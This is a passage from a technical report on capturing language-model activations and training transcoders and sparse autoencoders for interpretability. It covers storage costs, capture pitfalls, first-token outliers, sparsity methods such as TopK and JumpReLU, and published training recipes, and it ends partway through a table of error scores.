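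| One input-output pair | 2 × 8,192 bytes | 16,384 bytes |
| A billion tokens, one layer | 10⁹ × 16,384 bytes | about 16.4 TB |
| A billion tokens, 32 layers | 32 × 16.4 TB | about 524 TB |

At four bytes per number, every figure doubles. The text itself takes only a few gigabytes per billion tokens.

Google stored even more activations for Gemma Scope, its collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. At four bytes per number, the activations for 8 billion tokens at a single site of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 TiB (110 TB). Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 PiB (22,500 TB) in total. Most of this was for SAEs, which need one vector per token, while a transcoder usually needs two.

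The alternative is to run the language model during training and discard each vector after use. This needs almost no disk space, but every new training run repeats the forward passes. The extra computation per transcoder depends on how many transcoders share a pass. A common estimate is that a forward pass takes 2 arithmetic operations per parameter per token and a training step takes 6. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the forward pass takes about 16 billion operations per token. A transcoder with 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 features has about 1.07 billion parameters, so training it takes about 6.4 billion operations per token. If the researcher trains one transcoder at a time in a late layer, running the language model takes about two and a half times as much computation as training the transcoder. If 32 transcoders train at once on the same passes, running the language model adds only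 about 8 per cent to the computation for training them.

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. They were training many SAEs per site at different sparsity levels and wanted to be able to retrain at will. They would have favoured recomputing if disk space or reading speed had been limited, or if they had known all their training settings in advance. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a library for training transcoders that write to several layers, also found that stored activations are faster once training reuses them enough. However, they recommend recomputing for early experiments with settings and architectures, where Lieberum and colleagues found storage most useful. The better choice depends on what the experiments vary, because stored activations can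 be reused when only the sparsity changes at a fixed site, but not when the model, text or site changes.

According to Draye and colleagues, SAELens can compute activations during training, and a version of sparsify for cross-layer transcoders relies on this. For small experiments, storing activations is the obvious choice. Delisle and Tan captured 5 million vectors per model and drew from them about 82 million times in each training run, using each vector about 16 times on average. For GPT2-small, 5 million 768-dimensional vectors take about 15 GB at four bytes per number.

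Reading speed can also limit training, because transcoders and SAEs are shallow and finish each step quickly. One of Google's SAEs with about 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 vectors. Such a batch is about 59 MB at Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions and four bytes per number, so the disks have to deliver 1.3 GB per second. Transcoders train on pairs of vectors, which would double this rate. Google had several training runs share one data server, so that each read from disk served all of them.

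Compressing the activations reduces storage space and reading time. Draye and colleagues store each number as an 8-bit integer with a shared scale factor, then apply ordinary file compression, which together shrink the data by a factor of up to 3.6. They report a resulting error of 12.5 per cent. If this is a share of the vectors' length, the squared error is only about 1.6 per cent of the squared length. If it is a share of the squared length, it is large enough to affect training, because their transcoders leave only 20 to 30 per cent of the variance unexplained.

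As an example of the savings, they report that compression cut the activations for 300 million tokens of Llama 3.2 1B from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. That model has 16 layers and 2,048 dimensions, so 20 TB is enough for one vector per layer for each token at two bytes per number. Input-output pairs would need about 39 TB. The reported cut is also a factor of five, more than the 3.6 they measured. The calculation in the table above is therefore safer for planning disk space than a published total.

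### When the captured value is missing or wrong

To save time, software often merges several operations into one GPU program, called a fused kernel, so the intermediate results never reach the memory that a hook can read. Draye and colleagues speed up their transcoder's decoder with a fused kernel that looks up the decoder vectors of the active features and adds them in one operation. A hook can therefore read the total but not each feature's contribution. The same problem often occurs in language models when a kernel combines the residual addition with the normalisation that follows.

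Compilation can remove hooks as well as values. PyTorch can compile a model into a faster fixed program, and by default it doesn't check afterwards whether the hooks have changed, so a hook added after compilation may never run. The simplest solution is to capture activations from the uncompiled model, which runs more slowly.

**Models split over several devices.** Large models often need more than one graphics processor. If each device holds different layers, hooks work normally, although the captured vectors end up on different devices. If the devices share the neurons of each MLP sublayer, each one computes only part of the output:

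MLP(x) = W_down⁽¹⁾ h⁽¹⁾ + W_down⁽²⁾ h⁽²⁾

Here h⁽¹⁾ and h⁽²⁾ are the neurons on the two devices. Suppose the first device computes (0.3, 1.8) and the second computes (0.1, 1.0), so the full output is their sum, (0.4, 2.8). A hook that runs on the first device before the results are added captures only (0.3, 1.8), which has the right size and looks plausible. A transcoder trained on such outputs would imitate only half of the neurons.

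**Quantised weights.** Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, often eight or four, so that the model fits on a smaller device. Hooks still work, but they capture the inputs and outputs of the quantised MLP sublayer, and those inputs come from earlier layers that are also quantised. A transcoder trained on these pairs will imitate the quantised sublayer. That is fine for studying the quantised model, but the features may not carry over to the original.

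Most models run with 16-bit numbers. The common bfloat16 format keeps only about two to three significant decimal digits, and between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers. If one entry of the residual stream is 300 and the MLP sublayer adds 0.7, the sum rounds back to 300. Subtracting the stream before the sublayer from the stream after it would then give zero for the MLP's output. Converting to 32 bits afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits, so it is better to read the output directly, before it is added to the stream. The other common 16-bit format, float16, has finer steps but cannot represent numbers above 65,504. Delisle and Tan ran most of their models in float16 and the Gemma models in bfloat16, and trained their SAEs in 32-bit precision.

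**Inference engines without hooks.** Programs such as vLLM generate text much faster than ordinary PyTorch code, but their standard interface returns tokens and probabilities, not activations. A PyTorch hook attached to the model inside such an engine may not run, because vLLM by default saves time by recording sequences of GPU operations and replaying them without running any Python code. Researchers who need training text written by the model itself can generate it with the fast engine, then run it through an ordinary PyTorch version of the model to capture the activations. The two programs round slightly differently, so these activations will be close to those from the original generation but not identical.

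### Why the first token is often extreme

Even a correct capture can contain a few vectors far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found very large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream at a few tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations first appear in the output of the second layer, and in deeper layers most attention goes to the two tokens that have them. According to *House of Cards* (2024), some models have massive activations at the starting position whatever the text is, and others have them at delimiter tokens.

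Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the outliers to one or two early sublayers, mainly MLPs. The residual stream carries the large values through the middle layers, and one or a few late sublayers cancel them by adding values of opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the seventh layer's MLP adds them and the MLPs of the last two layers cancel them.

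A gated MLP sublayer can produce such values because it multiplies two functions of the same input. On the tokens in question, the gate's nonlinear function hardly changes its input, and for certain neurons the gate and the other function respond to almost the same direction s. Their product is then roughly a square, so an affected output dimension has the value

output ≈ λ (s · n)²

where n is the normalised input, s has length 1 and λ is a large constant. With 4,096 dimensions and no gain, n has length 64. If n points exactly along s, the square is 4,096. For an input in a random direction, the square is about 1 on average. A few tokens that line up with s can thus get outputs thousands of times larger than the others. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an even simpler trigger. In each model it examined, the outliers appear once a single fixed dimension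 of the input to that MLP sublayer passes a threshold.

The first token is a natural place for these outliers because it can attend only to itself. Its early activations don't depend on the rest of the text, and they are the same each time if every sequence begins with the same special token. Later tokens can direct attention to it when an attention head finds no useful information elsewhere, a pattern called an attention sink. Sun and colleagues say the outliers work like extra fixed parameters of the model. They also found that changing the normalisation can remove the outliers without removing the sinks.

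The outliers affect a transcoder mainly where an MLP sublayer writes or cancels them. Suppose a sublayer's usual output has length 10, but the first of every 128 tokens gets an output of length 1,000. The squared lengths of the other 127 outputs add up to 12,700, while the first token adds 1,000,000, almost 99 per cent of the total, so training on squared error would concentrate on that token. If the researcher also rescaled the vectors to a mean squared length of 1, the scale factor would be about 89, and an ordinary output would shrink from length 10 to about 0.11. The 8-bit storage described above would also lose precision. If the largest entry, 1,000, sets the scale, the steps between storable values are almost 8, and every entry smaller than about 4 rounds to zero.

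The problem is much smaller in the layers between, because normalisation brings the transcoder's input back to an ordinary length. Sun and colleagues also found that the middle sublayers typically write values to the affected dimensions that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the outliers already there. SAEs on the residual stream aren't protected in this way. Delisle and Tan found that on tokens with massive activations, SAEs for three models used about 63 of their 64 available features just to reconstruct the dominant direction.

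Many teams discard these tokens. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues excluded beginning-of-sequence, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski discard the first two positions when they measure how well transcoders reconstruct and replace MLP sublayers, and the first three when they compare derivatives. Filtering by position also works when the first token is not a special token. If a program cuts long documents into pieces without adding a beginning-of-sequence token, a piece may start mid-sentence, and in some models its first token will still have extreme activations.

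Whether a position filter works depends on the model. In the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, one direction accounts for 97 per cent of the variance, but its share fell to 3 per cent when Delisle and Tan excluded the first position. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7 per cent, so many of that model's outliers must be at other positions. A filter based on vector length can catch them. Qwen Scope, which presents a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, removes vectors of extreme length but doesn't give the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Each removed about 0.8 per cent of the vectors in the early and middle layers they tested, so the exact cutoff seems to matter little in those layers.

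The transcoder never learns what the MLP sublayer does at the discarded tokens. In most models, later tokens depend on the first one as an attention sink, so anyone who inserts the transcoder into the model should keep the original MLP sublayer at the discarded positions.

### Three checks on the captured data

Running the original MLP on the captured input should reproduce the captured output, apart from rounding differences of around one per cent or less. This check finds most mistakes about where the activations were captured. For example, the outputs will clearly differ if the input was captured before the normalisation gain but the model's weights are meant for the input after it. The check also catches input and output rows that no longer correspond after shuffling, partial sums from a model split over devices, and, in the Pythia models, an input that wrongly includes the same layer's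 attention output. If the target was captured after a second normalisation, the check has to apply that normalisation too.

Some mistakes pass this check. Padding tokens go through the MLP sublayer like other tokens, so their inputs and outputs match. The outputs also match if both the pair and the test come from a quantised model, and the researcher would have to run the full-precision sublayer to see the difference.

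A researcher can check the captured output by writing it back into the model. In a second pass on the same text, a hook replaces the MLP sublayer's output with the stored copy. The logits, the scores from which the model calculates its next-token probabilities, should stay the same. If they change, the researcher may have stored the values at too low a precision or written them to a different site from the one where they were read, for example by putting Gemma 3's p where m belongs.

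This check is not enough on its own, because the logits also stay the same if the hook never runs. Replacing the stored output with zeros should change the logits. If they don't change, the hook is not connected to the computation, which can happen with a compiled model.

A researcher can test the whole capture pipeline, including the choice of site, the scaling and the folding of the gain, by loading a released transcoder and checking that they can reproduce its published error. The test only works if they use the same kind of text and drop the same tokens as the publisher. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, measured their SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and left out the special tokens.

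Such a test can reveal a transcoder's activation function, the rule that turns the encoder's results into feature activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski used two released skip transcoders, which have an extra linear path from input to output, for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Neither release specifies the activation function. The standard formula uses ReLU, but many newer transcoders use TopK, which keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The weight files look the same for both.

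The researchers measured the Llama transcoder's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is its squared error divided by the variance of the target. A perfect copy scores 0, and always predicting the average output scores 1. The FVU was 0.15 with TopK and 0.99 with ReLU. One would expect a gap this large from weights trained with TopK, which keeps only 32 of this transcoder's about 131,000 features active per token. During training, TopK removed all the smaller positive values before they reached the decoder, so nothing pushed them towards zero. ReLU keeps these values, and together they outweigh the 32 useful ones.

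Shabalin and Piotrowski assumed that the Gemma 2 2B transcoder uses TopK, without measuring it. They then included the transcoder in a test of how well single features and single neurons detect labelled concepts. Neurons did better in all eight models, by the widest margin in Gemma 2 2B (about 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect). A wrong activation function could have contributed to that gap. Measuring the FVU with and without TopK, as they did for Llama, would show whether the assumption was right.

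## Training a transcoder

Training a transcoder on captured pairs of MLP inputs and outputs is a regression problem in which only a few features may be active at a time. The language model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent updates the transcoder's parameters, which are W_enc, b_enc, W_dec, b_dec and, in some designs, a threshold for each feature. Training methods differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity and how they keep features in use.

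### One training step

A step processes a batch of vectors, often 4,096 of them, in this order:

1. **Normalise.** The program divides the inputs and the targets by their fixed scale factors.
2. **Encode.** It computes a pre-activation for each feature, q = W_enc x + b_enc.
3. **Sparsify.** An activation function sets most of these numbers to zero. The result is the vector of feature activations, z.
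4. **Decode.** The transcoder's output is TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec.
5. **Compute the error.** The loss is the squared difference between TC(x) and the captured MLP output, averaged over the batch, plus any sparsity penalty.
6. **Update.** Backpropagation finds the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and an optimiser moves each parameter a little way downhill.

The small transcoder from the start of this report can take one such step on paper, leaving out the normalisation. On the input (2, 1), only feature 1 fires. The output is (0.5, 3), the target is (0.4, 2.8), and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.15. With a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent makes these changes:

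| Parameter | Before | Slope of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector of feature 1 | (0, 3) | (0.2, 0.4) | (−0.002, 2.996) |
| Output bias | (0.5, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.498, −0.004) |
| Encoder vector of feature 1 | (1, 0) | (2.6, 1.3) | (0.974, −0.013) |
| Encoder bias of feature 1 | −1 | 1.3 | −1.013 |

On the same input, feature 1 now fires at about 0.92, the output is about (0.50, 2.76), and the loss is about 0.10. Features 2 and 3 had an activation of zero, so the slopes for their parameters are zero and those parameters stay the same, as they will throughout training if the features never fire on any input.

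### The L1 penalty

The oldest method uses z = ReLU(q) and adds λ Σ z_j to the loss. Its known fault is shrinkage, as the small transcoder showed earlier, and weak features lose the largest share of their activation. Take a single feature with a decoder vector of length 1, and let z* be the activation that would minimise the squared error. The loss is then (z − z*)² + λz plus a constant, and its minimum is at

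z = z* − λ/2

or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a strong activation of 5 falls to 4.8, a loss of 4 per cent, while a weak one of 0.5 falls to 0.3, a loss of 40 per cent.

An L1 penalty can also be reduced by shrinking the activations without making them sparser. Dividing all the activations by 10 and multiplying the decoder vectors by 10 leaves the transcoder's output the same but makes the penalty ten times smaller. Many recipes prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder vectors. Lieberum and colleagues rescale each one to length 1 after every update. They also remove the part of the gradient that points along the vector, since the rescaling would undo its effect.

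### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK needs no penalty. It keeps only the k largest pre-activations at each token, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch: with B tokens, it keeps the k × B largest values, wherever they fall. Take two tokens, four features and k = 2:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 2, 0.3, 0.1, −1 |
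| TopK keeps | 5, 4 | 2, 0.3 |
| BatchTopK keeps | 5, 4, 3 | 2 |

The drawback of TopK is that it keeps the same number of features for every token. It drops a feature with a pre-activation of 3 from token A but keeps one at 0.3 for token B, which may be little more than noise. BatchTopK holds only the average number of features per token constant, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. But whether a feature fires then depends on the other tokens in the batch. If token B shared its batch with a token that had pre-activations of 6, 5, 4 and 3.5, token B would have no active features. Researchers therefore usually replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold after training, so that the transcoder can be used on single texts.

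### JumpReLU and its substitute gradient

JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ_j and learns it during training:

z_j = q_j if q_j > θ_j, otherwise 0

The loss includes a penalty of λ times the number of active features (L0). In the single-feature case above, an activation of z* reduces the squared error by z*² and adds λ to the penalty, so the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 0.04, features with activations below 0.2 turn off and those above it keep their full strength. Lieberum and colleagues point out that JumpReLU and TopK both separate choosing which features are active from estimating their strengths, while an L1 penalty ties the two together.

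The loss has no useful gradient with respect to a threshold. If θ_j rises from 1.00 to 1.01, the loss stays the same unless a pre-activation in the batch lies between those values, in which case it jumps. Backpropagation would therefore compute a gradient of zero in nearly every case, and the thresholds would never move.

The solution is to substitute an estimate for the true gradient, a technique called a straight-through estimator. The program looks at the pre-activations in a narrow window of width ε around the threshold and uses them to estimate how many activations a small move would switch off:

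slope of the count ≈ −(share of tokens with q_j inside the window) / ε

For example, suppose θ is 1, ε is 0.2, and one token in ten has a pre-activation between 0.9 and 1.1. The estimated slope is −0.1 / 0.2 = −0.5, so raising the threshold by 0.1 should lower the feature's average count by about 0.05 per token. A similar estimate gives the effect on the squared error.

The width ε must also be set, and a poor choice can spoil a training run. According to Lieberum and colleagues, a wide window gives steady but biased estimates, which lead to good sparsity but worse reconstruction. A narrow window gives estimates so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the network doesn't become sparse. They chose 0.001 for vectors with a mean squared length of 1.

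With a plain L0 penalty, the researcher chooses λ and finds out the resulting L0 only after training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, instead set a target L* and used a quadratic penalty:

λ (2 / L*) (‖z‖₀ − L*)²

This pulls the count up when it is too low and down when it is too high. The researchers say that the factor 2 / L* makes the slope at twice the target roughly match the ordinary penalty's slope. In the printed formula, however, the slope is 4λ at twice the target and λ at 1.25 times the target, so it helps to check which scale the code uses before implementing the formula.

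The penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies to each token, as the formula is written, or to the batch average. Suppose the target is 10 and two tokens have 5 and 15 active features. Their average is 10, so a penalty on the average would be zero. A penalty on each token would push both counts towards 10, which brings back some of the rigidity of TopK.

The window method estimates how often each feature fires, so training can also penalise individual features that fire too often. McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty to do this. In SAEs, an aggressive version of it eliminated every feature that fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

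### A tanh penalty weighted by decoder length

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained JumpReLU transcoders with a different penalty, which they take from Anthropic:

λ Σ tanh(c · |z_j| · ‖d_j‖)

Here d_j is the decoder vector of feature j and c is 4. The tanh function is almost linear near zero and levels off at 1. If the decoder vector has length 1, an activation of 0.1 adds 0.38λ to the loss, an activation of 1 adds 0.999λ, and an activation of 5 adds almost the same amount as an activation of 1. The penalty therefore approximately counts the strong features and barely shrinks their activations. It still shrinks weak features, because in that range it behaves like an L1 penalty.

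Multiplying by ‖d_j‖ prevents a feature from lowering its penalty by shrinking its activation and lengthening its decoder vector. Without the weighting, a feature with activation 1 and decoder length 1 could change to activation 0.01 and decoder length 100, and its penalty would fall from 0.999λ to 0.04λ even though its output stayed the same. With the weighting, the product inside the tanh is 4 in both cases, so the penalty doesn't change. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore don't need to hold the decoder vectors at a fixed length.

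### Features that stop firing

A dead feature never, or almost never, activates, so it takes up memory and computation but contributes little or nothing. Dead features tend to stay dead because, as the worked step shows, a feature with zero activation gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. Dunefsky and colleagues did nothing to revive such features, but later recipes use several remedies.

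**Auxiliary losses.** Zhao and colleagues treated a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, then forced it to activate through an extra loss with a weight of 1/32. The usual version of this loss measures how well the dead features alone can reconstruct the error left by the live features, which is (−0.1, −0.2) in the small example. This gives the dead features a gradient again and moves them towards reconstructing that error.

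**Pre-activation penalties.** Shabalin and Piotrowski add a small term to the loss of their JumpReLU transcoders:

3 × 10⁻⁵ × Σ ReLU(θ_j − q_j) ‖d_j‖

This term pushes up the pre-activation of every feature below its threshold with constant strength, regardless of how far below it is. The coefficient has to be tiny because the push also affects working features on all the tokens where they should be off. A possible weakness is that a feature can also lower this term by shortening its decoder vector. A feature that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss to counteract this, so its decoder may shrink towards zero, and the upward push shrinks with it.

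**Annealing.** Training can start with many active features per token and gradually reduce the number. Shabalin and Piotrowski lower k from 256 to 32 in their TopK transcoders, so each token updates eight times as many features at the start of training as at the end.

**Initialisation.** The starting values decide which features fire in the first steps. OpenMOSS recommends four settings for transcoders:

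- The decoder bias starts at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme vectors affect it much less than they affect the mean.
- The encoder bias starts from each feature's mean pre-activation.
- The program tries several scales for the encoder and decoder weights and keeps the one with the lowest initial error.
- The decoder weights start from the MLP sublayer's own weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried a related idea, starting the encoder at the MLP's neurons.

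OpenMOSS also advises against initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which is the normal choice for SAEs and the one Lieberum and colleagues made. An SAE's encoder and decoder vectors belong to the same space, so it is reasonable to start each feature reading from the same direction it writes to. That reasoning doesn't apply to a transcoder, whose encoder and decoder vectors belong to different spaces.

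The length of the initial encoder vectors matters too. Shabalin and Piotrowski's two pipelines draw the entries at random from different ranges. In the TopK pipeline the range depends on the dimension of the model, so every encoder vector starts with a length of about 0.58 whatever the transcoder's width. In the JumpReLU pipeline it depends on the width, so a wider transcoder starts with shorter vectors. For Gemma 3 4B, the stated range gives about 0.057 at 262,144 features and 0.029 at a million. (The paper's own figure for 262,144 features is about 0.1, which leaves out a factor of √(1/3).)

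By a rough calculation, most features in the widest transcoder would hardly fire even before the sparsity penalty took effect. The calculation assumes that the entries of the normalised input have a mean square of 1, the encoder biases are zero and the thresholds start at 0.1, which seems to be the value in the JumpReLU pipeline. A feature with a random encoder vector of length 0.58 would then fire on about 43 per cent of tokens, compared with 4 per cent at length 0.057 and about 0.02 per cent at length 0.029.

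### One million features on Gemma 3 4B

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran both pipelines at up to a million features on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They separated neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match one neuron of the original MLP, from the rest. In the JumpReLU run, every neuron feature stayed alive, but 66 per cent of the other features ended with a decoder vector shorter than 0.1, too short to contribute much even if they fired. In the TopK run, essentially all features kept firing. They attribute the lost features in the JumpReLU run to the short initial encoder vectors combined with the sparsity penalty.

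This looks like evidence for TopK over JumpReLU, but a further run points elsewhere. The researchers also trained TopK transcoders in the JumpReLU codebase, and counted how many features fired at least once on about 200,000 tokens:

| Training run | 262,000 features | 524,000 features | 1 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK pipeline, k = 64 | 259,000 | – | 895,000 |
| JumpReLU pipeline, L0 about 30 | 202,000 | 263,000 | 262,000 |
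| TopK in the JumpReLU codebase, k = 64 | 83,000 | 100,000 | 111,000 |

With the same k, TopK kept eight times as many features firing in one codebase as in the other. In the JumpReLU codebase, TopK did worse than JumpReLU. The cause must therefore be a difference between the codebases other than k, and the initial scale of the encoder vectors is a plausible candidate. If these vectors start short, the first few updates lengthen them by a large proportion, so the features that happen to be updated early may outgrow the rest and fill the top k places from then on.

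The starting scale is probably not the whole explanation, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one JumpReLU transcoder of 262,000 features with the longer starting vectors of the TopK pipeline, and some of its features still died. The two codebases also used different learning rates. Repeating a million-feature run with only the starting scale changed, and counting the live features, would show how much the scale matters.

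The count of firing features also overstates what the TopK pipeline achieved, because many features fire even though training has barely changed what they respond to. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder vectors of the features that match no neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, and for many the similarity was above 0.8. Two unrelated directions in 2,560 dimensions would have a similarity close to zero.

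### Matryoshka training

With an ordinary loss, the order of the features has no meaning, and all of them share the work. Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, adds a loss for smaller transcoders inside the large one:

loss = Σ_m ‖MLP(x) − TC_m(x)‖²

TC_m uses only the first m features. The early features have to give a reasonable approximation alone, and the later ones add detail.

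Researchers developed the method to counter feature absorption in SAEs. For example, an SAE might have one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short". But the specific feature's decoder vector can also include the direction for an initial S, which lets the SAE use one fewer active feature by leaving the general one off. The general feature then fails to fire on some words that begin with S, for no apparent reason. If the general feature belongs to a small inner network that doesn't contain the specific one, it has to fire on "short" as well.

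The inner sizes can be fixed or random. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a release of SAEs trained on 750 million tokens, uses fixed sizes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 features. The first two are smaller than the dimension of the residual stream, so that researchers can see which features an SAE learns first. Shabalin and Piotrowski used random sizes for a transcoder with 262,144 features on Qwen 3 4B. For each element of the batch, they drew a size between 20,480 and the full width on a logarithmic scale, then applied TopK within that group of features. About half of the draws used fewer than 73,000 features.

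The Matryoshka transcoder was compared with a plain TopK one on 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security". For each phrase, the comparison used the feature in each transcoder that best detected it. These selected features detected the phrases about equally well in both transcoders, but the text on which a feature fired most strongly contained its phrase for 21.7 per cent of those from the Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6 per cent of those from the plain one.

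This is better evidence for Matryoshka transcoders than the original argument about absorption, because Shabalin and Piotrowski say that absorption doesn't appear in their transcoders by default. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that all the models in that release used a version of the Matryoshka loss, and Google DeepMind's release post (2025) also lists the technique.

### Optimisers and schedules

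Most recipes use Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so rarely used parameters still get updates of a reasonable size. Adam normally also averages recent gradients to smooth the direction. Lieberum and colleagues switch this averaging off (β₁ = 0), so a feature's encoder stops changing as soon as the feature stops receiving a gradient, instead of drifting for some steps. Zhao and colleagues use AdamW, which also pulls all weights slightly towards zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK pipeline uses Dion, which adjusts the update of a whole weight matrix so that its main directions have equal size. The pipeline's learning rate of 0.01 therefore can't be compared with Adam's typical 0.00007.

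The sparsity penalty usually starts low, because a strong penalty would turn off many of the initially random features before they had learned anything. For the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient λ from zero to its final value over 10,000 steps, and McDougall and colleagues extended this to 50,000. Shabalin and Piotrowski raised λ throughout training for their JumpReLU transcoders.

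One training schedule for TopK transcoders holds k at 256 for 1,500 steps, lowers it to 32 by step 10,000 following a power law, and keeps it there for another 5,000 steps. If k is proportional to a power of the step number during the decline, it falls to about 68 by step 5,000, compared with 164 under a linear schedule. The transcoder therefore spends much more of its training near the sparsity at which people will use it.

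### Recipes

Five published recipes show how the settings have changed since 2024. A dash marks a missing value.

| | Dunefsky and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Shabalin and Piotrowski, TopK | Shabalin and Piotrowski, JumpReLU | McDougall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT2-small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B |
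| Width | 24,576 to 65,536 | 131,072 | 32,000 to 1 million | 262,000 to 1 million | 16,000 to 256,000 |
| Sparsity method | L1 penalty | TopK, k = 128 | TopK, k annealed from 256 to 32 | JumpReLU, tanh penalty | JumpReLU, quadratic L0 penalty |
| Tokens | 60 million | 10 billion, 4 passes | 490 million | 400 million | Probably 4 to 8 billion |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 4,096 | 32,768 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 4,096 |
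| Optimiser | Adam | AdamW | Dion | – | Adam |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hardware | – | 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs | – | – | Mostly 8 TPUv3 chips |

The figure of 490 million tokens is 15,000 steps multiplied by the batch size. In some experiments, Shabalin and Piotrowski ended at k = 64 or 128 instead of 32. The token count for Gemma Scope 2 is inferred from the first Gemma Scope, since the two share most of their method. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with 16,384 features and 8 billion for most of the wider ones.

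Training on that many tokens takes a lot of compute. Google's 131,000-feature SAE trained at 45 milliseconds per batch on eight TPUv3 chips, and at that speed 8 billion tokens take about a day. A suite with several sparsity levels at every layer needs hundreds of such runs.

Zhao and colleagues may have trained for longer than necessary, because their loss stopped improving after about 4,000 steps of a run planned to cover 40 billion tokens. Their batch size of 4,096 probably counts sequences, since it equals 32 GPUs times 32 items each times four rounds of gradient accumulation. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, 4,000 steps would cover about 17 billion tokens, a little under half of the planned total. If the batch size instead counts single vectors, the loss levelled off after only 16 million tokens.

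The table can't show which recipe is best, because the models, widths and data differ. Shabalin and Piotrowski's pipelines come closest to a fair comparison because they share a layer, dataset and batch size, but they still differ in several other settings.

**Chat models.** A transcoder for an instruction-tuned model can train on ordinary text, on conversations or on both. McDougall and colleagues start from the base model's transcoders and fine-tune them on chats, using prompts from public datasets and responses written by the Gemma models themselves. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar approach, training for one more pass on a million conversations. Their classifier's score for detecting faulty reasoning steps went from 75.9 to 76.0 on Boolean logic, from 92.5 to 91.4 on arithmetic and from 70.2 to 72.0 on school mathematics problems. They kept the original transcoders. The result suggests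 that chat data adds little for this purpose, although the classifier's score is an indirect measure of how well a transcoder imitates the MLP.

### What width, tokens and sparsity trade away

**Width.** A wider transcoder can give rare concepts their own features, so it usually reaches a lower error with the same number of active features. Training compute grows in proportion to the width, and each feature gets fewer examples. With an L0 of 50, an average feature fires once in about 5,200 tokens in a transcoder of 262,144 features, and once in about 20,000 in one of a million. Extra width doesn't always add live features. In the JumpReLU pipeline above, doubling the width from 524,000 to a million features added none.

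**Tokens.** More training text mainly helps a transcoder learn rare features. A concept that appears once in 10 million tokens would appear 6 times in the 60 million tokens that Dunefsky and colleagues used, about 40 times in 400 million and 800 times in 8 billion. Training compute again grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

**Sparsity.** A larger L0 lowers the error but gives people more active features to read. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, one token activates 680 features with an L0 of 20 in each layer and 5,100 with an L0 of 150. A very low L0 also leaves more features unused. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders with a million features, 939,000 fired at k = 128, 895,000 at k = 64 and 754,000 at k = 32.

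Since a lower error normally costs more active features, no single setting is best. Researchers instead train several transcoders of the same width with different values of λ, k or the L0 target, and plot each one's error against its L0. Four invented results show how to read such a plot:

| Transcoder | L0 | Fraction of variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.30 |
| B | 50 | 0.20 |
| C | 60 | 0.22 |
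| D | 150 | 0.12 |

B has both fewer active features and a lower error than C, so there is no reason to use C. None of A, B and D beats another on both measures, so they form the frontier for that width. A new training method is an improvement if its frontier lies below the old one. A single transcoder with a lower error does not show that the method is better if it also has more active features.

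McDougall and colleagues published such a sweep so that users can choose. Every layer of each Gemma 3 model has transcoders with two widths and L0 targets of 10 and 100. Four layers per model have three widths and targets of 10, 50 and 150. Each combination comes as both a standard and a skip transcoder. The quadratic penalty seems to have kept L0 close to the targets: Shabalin and Piotrowski measured L0 values of 47 and 154 for two of the transcoders at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, presumably those with targets of 50 and 150. The sparser one is probably the better starting point for tracing a circuit by hand, and the other for imitating the MLP as closely as possible.

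## Measuring reconstruction error

The training loss measures how far a transcoder's output is from the MLP sublayer's output, but the loss also depends on the scale of the activations. Researchers therefore usually report the error relative to the target. They do this in several ways, and the same transcoder can look excellent on one score and mediocre on another.

### Four scores for one error

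In this section, y is the MLP sublayer's output at a token, ŷ is the transcoder's output, and ȳ is the mean of y over the evaluation text. All averages below are over tokens.

| Score | Formula | Perfect value |
|---|---|---|
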